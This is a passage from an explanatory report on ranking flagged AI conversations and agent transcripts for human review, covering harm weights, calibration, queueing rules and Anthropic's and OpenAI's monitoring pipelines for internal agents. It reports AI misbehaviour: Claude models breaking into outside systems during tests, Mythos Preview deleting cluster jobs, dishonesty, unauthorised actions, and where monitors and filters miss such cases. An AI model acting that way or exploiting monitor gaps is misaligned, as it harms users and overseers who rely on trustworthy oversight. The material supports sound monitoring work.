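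Ranking by harm per minute can pick the wrong cases when the queue is very short. The best choice for a reviewer with 40 minutes is Y and Z, worth 80 units, but a reviewer who follows the ranking reads Y and X and then has too little time for Z. In a queue of hundreds this hardly matters, because the ranking loses at most the expected harm of the first case that doesn't fit.

### Who sets the harm weights

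A monitor can estimate how likely a case is to be harmful, and transcript length is a fair guide to reading time. It takes a value judgement to decide how many cases of advertising spam are as bad as one stolen database. The people accountable for the service should make that judgement in writing, with advice from specialists in each harm. Otherwise, each reviewer will make it differently, or whoever writes the monitor's instructions will make it without meaning to.

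*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a monitor at Anthropic that assigns tiers of harm. Its instructions define the tiers and give specific examples of each, and the tier it assigns helps determine what people review.

Some errors in the weights matter much more than others. Y stays ahead of X unless the operator sets its harm below 240 instead of 1,000, so a fourfold error doesn't change their order. But raising Z's harm from 100 to just over 120 moves it ahead of X. An error in the weight for a common category does the most damage. If 500 cases a day look like X and the operator sets their harm at 50 instead of 10, each is worth 6 units a minute. All 500 then go ahead of Y, which waits behind almost 42 hours of reading.

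Operators can easily check how much the ranking depends on each weight by re-ranking last week's cases with that weight halved and then doubled. If the top of the queue barely changes, they don't need to debate the weight's exact value.

### Why likelihood ratios give the best order

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result in 1933 that gives the best order for finding violations when harm and reading time are ignored. A score's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common that score is among violations than among harmless cases. For a fixed number of false alarms, taking cases in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, gives the highest possible recall.

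In the worked example, scores above cut-off A are about 30,000 times as common among harmful conversations as among harmless ones. The ratio is about 300 for scores between A and B, and 22 for scores between B and C. An operator who can handle 1,000 false alarms should review everything above B, which catches 60 harmful conversations. If the operator skipped the conversations between A and B and instead reviewed enough of those between B and C to produce the same 990 false alarms, they would lose 30 harmful conversations and gain about two. Any other departure from the order would also catch fewer harmful conversations for the same number of false alarms.

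Ranking cases by likelihood ratio usually gives the same order as ranking them by probability of harm, because the odds of harm are the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio. The two orders can differ when cases come from groups with different base rates. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations from new accounts is harmful, and one in 100,000 from old accounts. A ratio of 50 on a new account then gives odds of about 1 to 20, while a ratio of 1,000 on an old account gives odds of about 1 to 100. Account age is also evidence, and the two orders match again once the ratio includes it.

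### When a score has to be a real probability

Ranking by probability needs only the right order. A monitor could report the square of every probability, or its square root, and reviewers would read the same cases in the same sequence. Once the operator multiplies by harm, the numbers themselves matter. Here are the same three cases with true probabilities, with their square roots (which overstate them) and with their squares (which understate them):

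| Case | True probability | Harm per minute | Overstated | Harm per minute | Understated | Harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Y | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.22 | 22 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Sorting by probability puts the cases in the order X, Z, Y for all three sets of scores. Sorting by harm per minute gives the order Y, X, Z with the true probabilities and Y, Z, X with the overstated ones. The understated probabilities put Y last, although it is the most urgent case.

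The usual fix is to replace the monitor's number with a frequency. The operator groups past cases by score, has people review some from each group, and uses the share that turn out to be harmful. In the worked example, about 2.9% of conversations scoring between A and B are harmful, so the operator uses 2.9% as the probability for any conversation in that range, whatever number the monitor gave.

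This works well near the top of the list but badly at the bottom. Below cut-off C, about one conversation in 50,000 is harmful, and no team will read enough of them to measure that rate. Errors in the estimated probability matter most for catastrophic harms, because a monitor that estimates 1% when the true figure is 0.01% makes every such case look a hundred times more urgent than it is. It is safer to reserve a fixed share of review time for these harms than to rely on multiplying probability by severity.

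### Breaking ties

Language models often give many cases the same score. If 500 cases tie for the top score and 25 of them are harmful, reviewers who can read only 100 will find about five harmful cases by reading in random order. Software that breaks ties by arrival time does no better on average, and it prioritizes cases by a rule that nobody chose.

Averaging scores over repeated runs, as Pramod and colleagues did, makes them finer. One run on a scale of 1 to 10 has ten possible results, and the average of five runs has 46. But five runs take five times as much compute, and cases that get a 10 on every run remain tied. A monitor can also use the probability that a model gives to its verdict instead of the verdict itself. Pramod and colleagues did this with guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text safe or unsafe. Harm weights and reading times also separate cases with equal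 scores, without extra model runs. If ties remain, a second monitor needs to score only the tied cases.

### Combining cheap and expensive monitors

A large model that reads whole transcripts is usually too expensive to run on everything, so operators filter the transcripts with a cheaper monitor first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this when it looked for more incidents like the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2% of the total.

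When a monitor that uses little computation screens cases for one that uses more, the second can't recover what the first misses. If the first passes on 90% of harmful cases and the second recognises 90% of those, together they catch 81%. Anthropic's first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts. It relied on an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The first monitor should therefore have a low threshold for passing cases on, since its false alarms use computation and not a reviewer's time.

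Two monitors can also score the same case. If their mistakes are unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply. A flag at cut-off C leaves the odds of harm at about 1 to 125, and a flag from a second monitor with a ratio of 20 raises them to about 1 to 6. The second flag adds much less if both monitors wrongly flag the same penetration testers as criminals. A mediocre second monitor can therefore add more information than a good one if its mistakes differ more from the first monitor's.

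*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* treats monitors and interventions as competing uses of one budget. Its algorithm tries every way of choosing which monitors to run and when, and uses likelihood ratios to decide which outputs get an intervention. In a code review test, this more than doubled the recall of a naive baseline. The paper also shows that two monitors together can perform better than either alone.

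In a review queue, a second opinion is most useful for cases ranked near the point where reviewers will stop for the day. Reviewers will read the cases at the very top anyway, and a case far below that point is unlikely to move up enough to be reviewed.

### Message, conversation or account

A single message is quick to read and can be flagged early, but it may give too little context to judge. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the pattern across many requests distinguishes the two.

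The system first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a summary of a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing interactions that a reviewer can check. Anthropic staff compared the individual summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions didn't specifically cover.

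To rank accounts, a monitor has to combine the scores of their conversations. If it uses only the highest score, an account with 200 conversations that each have a 1% chance of being harmful scores just 1%, even though two of them are harmful on average. Adding up the probabilities accounts for this, but it also pushes large customers to the top. A business with 100,000 conversations at the ordinary base rate of 0.01% would have ten harmful ones on average, so it would outrank the smaller account.

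Dividing by reading time corrects for this. At three minutes a conversation, the small account takes ten hours to read and the business takes 5,000 hours, so a reviewer finds a hundred times as many harmful conversations per hour in the small account.

### How to tell whether a ranking is good

Researchers most often report AUC (also written AUROC), which compares random pairs of harmful and harmless cases from the whole list, although reviewers see only the top. Imagine two monitors for the million conversations in the worked example, and reviewers who can read 1,000:

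| Monitor | Where it puts the 100 harmful conversations | AUC | Harmful ones in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Just below 5,000 harmless ones | 0.995 | 0 |
| Q | 50 at the very top, 50 scattered at random | 0.75 | 50 |

P has a nearly perfect AUC but is useless to these reviewers, while Q finds half of the harmful conversations. P might still work well as a low-compute first monitor, because its top 5,100 conversations include every harmful one.

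Two other measures describe the part of the list that reviewers read. Recall at budget is 0% for P and 50% for Q. *Precision among the top k*, the share of the first *k* cases that are harmful, is 0% for P and 5% for Q when *k* is 1,000. If the queue ranks by harm, the operator should weight both measures by harm too. Otherwise, a monitor that finds a lot of spam will look better than one that finds a few serious attacks.

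Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on their benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts. They avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful cases, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real use. They report recall with the false positive rate capped at 10%, which is far too high for a large service. One part of the benchmark has only 583 harmless transcripts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean less than one false flag. Measuring a rate that low with any confidence takes tens of thousands of harmless cases.

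The benchmark also tests when a monitor raises its first flag. A flag is well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm. This window was typically ten messages long when a user pursued a harmful goal over several requests, and two when the harmful instruction arrived in a tool's output. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on the tasks with several requests, but every monitor was poor at placing its first flag inside the window. Poor timing is a serious fault in a monitor that blocks, but it matters less in offline review because the reviewer can read the rest of the transcript. A misplaced flag still wastes some of the reviewer's time.

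### Precision on live traffic

In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A model card describes how a model works and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for such a classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch, says the card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

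Most of the difference between a classifier's precision in testing and in use can come from the base rate, the share of images that are abusive. A classifier that catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others has a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half abusive, but only 8% on a site where one image in 10,000 is abusive. A site that planned its review team around the test result would have far too few reviewers.

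OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Reviewers would therefore have about half as many images to check, and each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. Other sites can't tell from this what precision to expect, because it could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

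At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, another early partner, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Differences in traffic can't explain the whole gap, because fal counted confirmed material among only its most confident flags, while invideo AI counted bans. Any site that adopts the classifier will still have to measure precision on its own uploads before it sets a cut-off.

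A single recall figure can also hide lower recall for some groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, cite figures from OpenAI's model card showing that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. In a ranked queue, lower scores would put those children's cases further down, where reviewers may never reach them. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better.

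### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment, the short report that Claude writes after each reply, includes a priority score for human review. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method in October 2026, compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with the labels of a stronger classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority.

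Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), puts the extra computation at under 2%. According to the report, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, studied Anthropic's full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. Anthropic then rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to the stronger model's. The priority score is therefore a learned imitation of the stronger model's scores, not a probability multiplied by a chosen harm weight.

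Larger models did much better, with recall at the same 1% false positive rate rising from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Self-assessment also worked on harms missing from its training. When Anthropic removed all the fraud examples, recall on fraud stayed at 80% to 90% or more.

Anthropic uses the results offline. Each night, software groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to the safety team. 凤凰网 reports that one search found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

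The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose that classifier catches 90% of truly harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those. The true recall of self-assessment is then between about 70%, if it flags none of the harmful conversations the classifier missed, and about 80%, if it flags all of them. Neither the 78% nor the 94% measures how well the priority score orders the flags. Reviewers in the worked example depend on that order because they have time for 1,000 cases and would face about 10,000 false flags a day.

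O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that Claude is judging a conversation it has just taken part in. Whatever persuaded Claude to help with something harmful may also persuade it that the conversation was fine. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation, but it took no part in it.

One reply is that understanding matters more. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models can find subtler problems. The rise from 16% to 96% fits that. Since June, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. That makes it a useful addition to those methods, but doesn't show that it could replace them. Anthropic runs it as one layer among several, and O'Shei also expects companies to keep both self-assessment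 and outside checks.

The objection is much stronger when Claude itself may have done something wrong. Self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude took actions that users hadn't authorised, but a model that deceived people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments. Developers often build separate monitors from their own models too, and monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies to test these monitors. Reserving part of the review budget for cases that a separate monitor scores high and self-assessment scores low also gives some protection.

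## Running the queue as cases keep arriving

In practice, cases arrive all day, so the queue is not the fixed list this report has assumed so far. Some cases do more harm with every hour they wait, and a low-ranked case may never reach a reviewer because more urgent ones keep arriving ahead of it. Social media companies have worked on this problem the longest, partly because they can measure the harm of a delay by counting how many times people view a rule-breaking post while it waits for review.

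### How Meta orders its queue

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Meta used in 2021, when about 15,000 reviewers examined over 2 million posts a day.

The queue starts with many risk models, each built to detect one kind of violation. Some are classifiers trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others are simple rules that match particular phrases. Software removes the posts that unambiguously violate policy, and the other flagged posts go to reviewers, who have limited time to check them.

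The models' scores aren't directly comparable, since a 0.8 from the hate speech model may indicate less severe content than a 0.5 from the nudity model. The system therefore divides each model's scores into ranges and learns a multiplier for each range from the severity that reviewers found there. If a post receives those two scores and their multipliers are 0.5 and 1.2, the converted scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the system uses the higher one, 0.6, as the post's predicted severity.

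Reviewers give verdicts only on posts they have read, so a new risk model's flags could stay at the bottom of the queue because nobody had checked any of them. Meta handles this with a *contextual bandit*, a learning method that balances using options that have worked well against trying options with little data. The bandit adds a bonus to any multiplier based on few verdicts, and the bonus shrinks as verdicts come in. It updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older verdicts less weight. When racist comments using particular emojis followed the European football championship final, Meta quickly wrote a rule to flag those emojis in football discussions. The bandit can learn within hours how good such a rule is, and lower its multiplier when the trend passes.

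The next step combines severity with reach:

integrity value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe posts from ranking too low when few people will see them. Without it, a post with severity 100 and 50 expected views has a value of 5,000, while a post with severity 4 and 20,000 expected views has a value of 80,000. Adding a constant of 1,000 to the expected views raises the values to 105,000 and 84,000, so the severe post goes first. Whenever a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the post whose integrity value is changing fastest.

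Meta first tried a simpler design that gave each type of violation a fixed amount of reviewer time, but it couldn't keep up as violations changed. Meta then used a single model to rank everything, which did better overall but was less precise on particular violations than the specialised models. In a twelve-day test in August 2021, covering over 2 million reviews, the bandit raised the total integrity value by 13% over that single model with the same number of reviewers. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it. The 95% confidence interval for the 13% gain runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the test is decent evidence that the bandit helped but leaves the size of the gain very uncertain.

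For AI companies, the closest equivalent to view counts is what an account or agent could still do before someone stops it, which is harder to predict. Delaying review is risky when an agent is still running with access to a database, but carries almost no risk when the case is a finished conversation on a dormant account.

### Ranking by the cost of waiting

Meta's last step adapts the *cµ rule* from queueing theory. *c* is the harm a case does per hour of waiting, and *µ* is the number of such cases a reviewer could finish in an hour. Reviewers take the case with the highest *c* × *µ* first.

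Suppose case M does 10 units of harm an hour and takes 30 minutes to review, while case N does 6 units an hour and takes 10 minutes. Multiplying harm per hour by reviews per hour gives M a score of 10 × 2 = 20 and N a score of 6 × 6 = 36, so N goes first. M does about 1.7 units of harm during the 10 minutes it waits. If M went first, N would wait 30 minutes and do 3 units.

This order is the best possible when each case does harm at a known, steady rate. A variant, the *cµ/θ rule*, suits queues where cases can drop out without being reviewed, as when a post stops drawing views. It replaces the current rate of harm with the total further harm expected from a case if nobody reviews it. Ranking by expected harm per minute of review works the same way.

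Both rules can fail when the cost of waiting is uncertain and will soon become clearer. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, give an example with three kinds of post:

| Post | Harm in the first period | Harm in each of the next four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Video that fades | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Video that spreads | 3 | 6 | 27 |

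One text and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers have time for one post. A new video is equally likely to fade or spread, and nobody can tell which until the next period. The new video has higher current harm than the text (3 against 2) and higher expected total harm (15 against 10). Under both rules, reviewers therefore always check the new video and never a text, and the loss is 10 per period.

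Letting each new video wait one period is better, because half of them fade and need no review. When a video spreads, the reviewer removes it, and otherwise reviews the new text. Every video now does 3 units of harm and half the texts do 10, for an average loss of 8.

To find this order in general, Gocmen and colleagues assign a review a value equal to the harm one more review would prevent elsewhere. In the example, another review would save one more text, so this value is 10. A case's priority is the harm it will do this period plus its expected future harm. The future part can never exceed the value of a review, because a reviewer could still step in later. The new video scores 3 + ½ × 10 = 8, the new text scores 2 + 8 = 10, and a video that has started to spread scores 6 + 10 = 16.

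The researchers tested a simplified version on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos. It cut views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with ranking by current views or predicted remaining views, both weighted by the probability of a violation. Reviewers could prevent the same number of violating views in 11% to 20% fewer hours. The view counts were real, but the researchers drew the violation probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A misuse queue has far more cases near zero, so the savings there could differ substantially.

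The reasoning should apply to an account that has sent one ambiguous request and will probably send another soon, because waiting would do little harm and the second request may resolve the ambiguity. It doesn't apply to an agent that may be about to delete a database, because nearly all the harm would come in the first period.

### Trying changes in a simulator first

Real queues break other assumptions of the theory too. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) notes that at Facebook, arrivals and staffing vary over time, more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, and nobody knows how severe a case is until someone reviews it. Live experiments are also hard to interpret, because reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others. Facebook therefore built QUEST, a simulator that replays past cases, view counts and reviewers' schedules under different rules.

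Facebook used simulations to plan staffing, choose the scores at which people would check the classifiers' decisions, compare ranking formulas and divide reviewers between queues. In these simulations, the value of a review depended on predicted views, severity and how long the review would take.

One simulation modeled a team in Texas taking over a second queue. Total review work rose only from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, still within the 1,660 hours of reviewer time available, but the average time from a case's arrival to its decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. The team's spare time fell from 59 hours to 7, roughly a factor of eight, while turnaround time rose by a factor of seven. That is about what simple queueing models predict, since delay in them is inversely proportional to spare capacity. A manager who plans for reviewers to be busy 99% of the time can therefore expect long waits.

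### Sending fewer cases when the queue is long

Ranking settles which case is next, but the operator also has to decide which cases join the queue at all. One method is the pair of fixed cut-offs already described, with reviewers getting the cases in between. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that this decision should depend on the backlog as well as on how uncertain the software is. Their rule sends a case to a person if:

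weight × expected loss per day from trusting the software × days the loss would last ≥ number of similar cases already waiting

If the weight is 0.5 and trusting the software on a post would lose 2 units a day for 30 days, the left side is 30, so the post joins the queue only while 30 or fewer similar posts are waiting. A post with an expected loss of 10 units a day would join until the queue reached 150. As the queue grows, a case must be more uncertain to join it.

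Two extremes show why the backlog matters. Suppose one new post arrives per period and a reviewer needs two periods to check each one. If software decides every case, the reviewer has nothing to do. If every post goes to the reviewer in order of arrival, the queue grows until the reviewer spends all their time on posts that are no longer harmful by the time they are checked.

Lykouris and Weng also simulated a service whose staffing switched between nine reviewers and two. Their rule performed close to an idealised benchmark, while five policies that ignored the backlog did much worse, including one that knew the arrival rates and staffing levels. The model assumes reviewers never make mistakes, which favours any policy that uses them. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly finds that when people check AI-written drafts, the level of risk that justifies a check should rise as the backlog grows. *To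 Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a more recent study of the problem, minimises a total that includes penalties for both reviewing and waiting.

A backlog can also stop the software from learning. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, 95% of videos were harmful, but reviewers always worked on the longest queue, which was always text posts, so they never saw a video. The software had no verdicts on videos to learn from and left all of them up. Adding a separate queue for kinds of post that the software couldn't yet classify fixed this. Reviewers checked that queue first, but it held only one post at a time, so it took up little of their time.

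### A day of double traffic

In the worked example, 1,060 conversations a day score above cut-off B, and 60 of them are harmful. Suppose reviewers can read 1,166 a day, 10% more than arrive. If traffic doubles for one day, 2,120 conversations score above B, and 954 of them are still unread at the end of the day.

With a fixed cut-off, those 954 become a backlog. Reviewers have enough spare time to clear 106 a day, so the backlog from one busy day takes nine more days to clear. With no spare time, it would never clear. With a moving cut-off, reviewers read the 1,166 highest-scoring conversations and the software discards the rest overnight. This leaves no backlog, but if harmful conversations are spread evenly between cut-offs A and B, about 28 of them are never read.

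A third option is to keep the unread conversations and rank them together with the new ones:

| Rule | Harmful conversations above B never read | Days to catch up | Total wait of harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, oldest first | 0 | 9 | about 270 days |
| Moving cut-off, unread cases discarded | about 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranked queue, unread cases kept | 0 | 9 | about 140 days |

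Harmful conversations wait half as long in the ranked queue as in the oldest-first queue, because the conversations left over each night are the ones least likely to be harmful. Keeping leftovers in the ranked queue is better than discarding them if an unread harmful conversation would go on doing harm for more than about five days. For the oldest-first queue, the harm would have to last more than about ten days. After the surge, reviewers who discard unread cases can use their spare time to read conversations below cut-off B, but 954 of those would include only about two harmful ones.

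If traffic stays doubled, the fixed cut-off adds 954 conversations to the backlog every day, and within two weeks a new conversation waits more than eleven days for review. The operator then has to raise the cut-off, hire reviewers or accept that some cases will never get a review.

### Moderators who don't rank

Many experienced moderators don't always rank their queue. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators, whose communities send reported and filtered posts to a shared queue. Of the 106 who used the queue, 56 said they worked straight through it at least part of the time. One said that "the order is irrelevant" and that all that mattered was reviewing every report.

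Ranking makes little difference for a team that clears its queue. One moderator in the survey usually had fewer than 150 items and finished in under ten minutes. If people read everything within minutes, ranking can't change what they find and hardly changes how long anything waits. Ranking starts to matter when some cases wait for days or never get read.

Others took the newest reports first because those arguments were still going on. Some took the oldest first because it seemed fairer or because a filter might be holding back a legitimate post. AI services can also restrict legitimate users. When software has already restricted an account, a delay may hurt a user who did nothing wrong, and ranking by likely harm puts the most innocent-looking users last. Restricted accounts therefore belong in a separate queue, with the oldest cases first.

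A few moderators looked for clusters of reports, which often led them to a bigger dispute. Some cleared the obvious cases before the hard ones. The researchers wanted a range of practices and didn't try to estimate how common each one is, so the figure of 56 is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole.

The survey also found problems that no ranking formula solves. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had worked on a report at the same time as another moderator, and some teams with a permanent backlog lost time this way. Software can prevent this by assigning a case to the first person who opens it. Some moderators also skipped reports they weren't sure about, sometimes without leaving a note for the next person. In a ranked queue, a hard case could stay near the top for days while each reviewer assumes a colleague will take it. Sending a case to a named specialist after a set number of skips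 would prevent that.

### Cases that nobody reaches

When a queue holds more cases than reviewers can read, the operator needs to set rules for the unread ones. Otherwise, the software's defaults will apply.

**Expiry.** In Gocmen and colleagues' model, a post leaves the queue once it will draw no more views, because a review could no longer prevent harm. For an AI service, the end of a conversation is too early to drop a case, because the same account may return. A better test is whether a review could still prevent harm by that user or agent. The operator should record an expired case as unreviewed, because counting it as harmless would make the monitor look better than it is.

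Some cases need a decision by a deadline. For queues with such cases, Makhijani and colleagues tested a priority score that adds a waiting-time term to the probability that a case is urgent. If the term grows by 0.02 a day, a case that starts at 0.05 overtakes a new case at 0.25 after ten days. In the simulation, a larger waiting term led to fewer missed deadlines but slower decisions on urgent cases. If the queue is permanently overloaded and cases never expire, every case eventually reaches the top, and reviewers end up spending their time on old cases that are unlikely to be urgent.

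**Reserved capacity.** A strict ranking can leave whole categories unreviewed. Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways to divide reviewers' time among three groups of queues, where the first and third groups held most of the valuable cases. Under strict ranking, reviewers finished each group in order before starting the next. The alternative gave 60% of assignments to the first and third groups together and 40% to the second. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, because they spent nearly all their time on the first group. With more reviewers, the 60/40 split did better because reviewers could reach the third group without finishing the second.

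Meta's early experience is a reason not to divide up all review time in advance. Reserving a small share for the most severe categories avoids most of that problem, if reviewers move to the general queue when the reserved one is empty. For the team in the surge example, a 5% reserve would guarantee about 58 reads a day for those categories, however much spam arrives.

Even when no one has read a case, the software either leaves it alone or restricts it. In 2025, Meta decided to wait for user reports before acting on lesser violations, which in effect left those posts up by default.

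The 954 conversations left over from the surge include about 28 harmful ones. With the same losses as earlier (1,000 for a harmful conversation left alone and 20 for a wrongful block), leaving them all alone loses about 28,000 and blocking them all loses about 18,500. Blocking is therefore the better default, even though each conversation is 97% likely to be harmless. As before, a more harmful block, such as an account suspension, would make it better to leave them alone.

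The default also has to take effect early. Once about a third of the harm has happened, blocking these conversations prevents less harm than it causes, even if the harm from a wrongful block is set at only 20. A block that starts only when a case expires would therefore come too late to do much good. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software's decision applies as soon as a post arrives, and a reviewer who gets to it later reverses the decision if it was wrong. An AI service could do the same with a mild restriction, such as a weaker model or no access to risky tools. The restriction would end when a reviewer clears the case, or after a set time if nobody does.

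## How AI companies reduce millions of transcripts to a few dozen for human reading

AI companies use their own models as agents for coding and research, and they monitor those agents mostly offline. The agents produce far more text than any team could read. Software filters the transcripts in several stages, each discarding most of what it receives, and people read what is left. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about how they do this.

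### Anthropic's pipeline for its own agents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes two monitors that both run on the model Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which in a long task contains most of what the agent has done so far. They cover most of Anthropic's internal users, but at very different rates:

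| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads only the output | Monitor that also reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The most common agent software | All output with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent acts |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of output with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | – | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags.

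A 25% sample covers more than a quarter of the agents' work, because each later prompt repeats the earlier actions. If ten more exchanges follow an action, the chance that at least one of the eleven exchanges is sampled is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or 96%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 2%. Coverage therefore depends mostly on which software an employee uses.

The first monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read and the second flagged 1%. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, which removes 95% of the second monitor's flags. Out of a million exchanges, the second monitor flags about 10,000, and 500 remain after filtering. A summarising tool like the one Sumers and colleagues built picks out the most worrying of these, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 full transcripts a week and escalate some of them.

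In April the pipeline covered only a minority of the agents' work in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for training and testing. It left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and most evaluations, including the kind of cybersecurity test where Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again describes internal monitoring in detail. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

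### What the filter discards

Anthropic tested the second stage by planting five transcripts in a day's traffic. Staff had written them while playing a misbehaving agent in an exercise. The second stage surfaced four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 28% to 99%, so the filter might miss very few of the transcripts that matter or most of them. If it had surfaced 80 of 100 planted transcripts, the interval would run from about 71% to 87%.

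The test also didn't measure whether the sample would have included those transcripts in normal use, or whether a researcher would have recognised the problem in a summary. Anthropic ran no such test on the filter behind the other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without checking the effect on recall. A rule that removes a common false alarm can easily remove a rare true one, and running the same planted transcripts after every change would be a simple way to check for this.

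This happened with two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasised the most dangerous scenarios, such as sabotage of safety research, and accidental deletion wasn't among them.

Anthropic says it would have wanted the pipeline to surface these incidents, so the filter applied harm weights that the company didn't agree with. Ranking an accident below possible sabotage is still defensible with 50 reading slots a week. Operators can look for such disagreements by checking, each time an incident comes to light some other way, whether a monitor had flagged it and which stage dropped it. This requires keeping the discarded flags.

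The pipeline found several of the most serious actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, as well as several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In the system OpenAI described in March 2026, a strong model (then GPT-5.4 Thinking) reads the agent's whole conversation, including its reasoning and tool calls, and assigns a severity level. OpenAI said the more severe cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. That is fast enough to interrupt an agent that works for hours, but not to stop a single destructive command.

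According to IT Brief UK, the system had by then run for five months and read tens of millions of coding transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these conversations. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious misbehaviour such as consistent scheming.

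OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the 50 transcripts that people read at Anthropic. If the number of agents doubled, OpenAI's alerts would roughly double too, because its severity levels work like a fixed cut-off. Anthropic's summarising tool picks the worst of what it receives, so people there could still read 50 transcripts, but these would be half as large a share of the total.

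The absence of top-level alerts is good news, but how much it shows depends on the monitor's recall, the share of severe cases it recognises. When a count is zero, the true average could still be as high as about three (at 95% confidence). Zero alerts in five months is therefore consistent with up to about four severe cases if the monitor recognises 80% of them, and up to about 30 if it recognises only 10%. Either number would be a tiny fraction of tens of millions of transcripts, but even one successful case of sabotage could be serious.

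OpenAI later built a monitor that can pause a long-running agent's session and ask the user to look more closely. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI already knew about these incidents, so the replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The first person to judge an alert is also now the user, who wants the job finished, rather than a safety specialist.

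### How little people read

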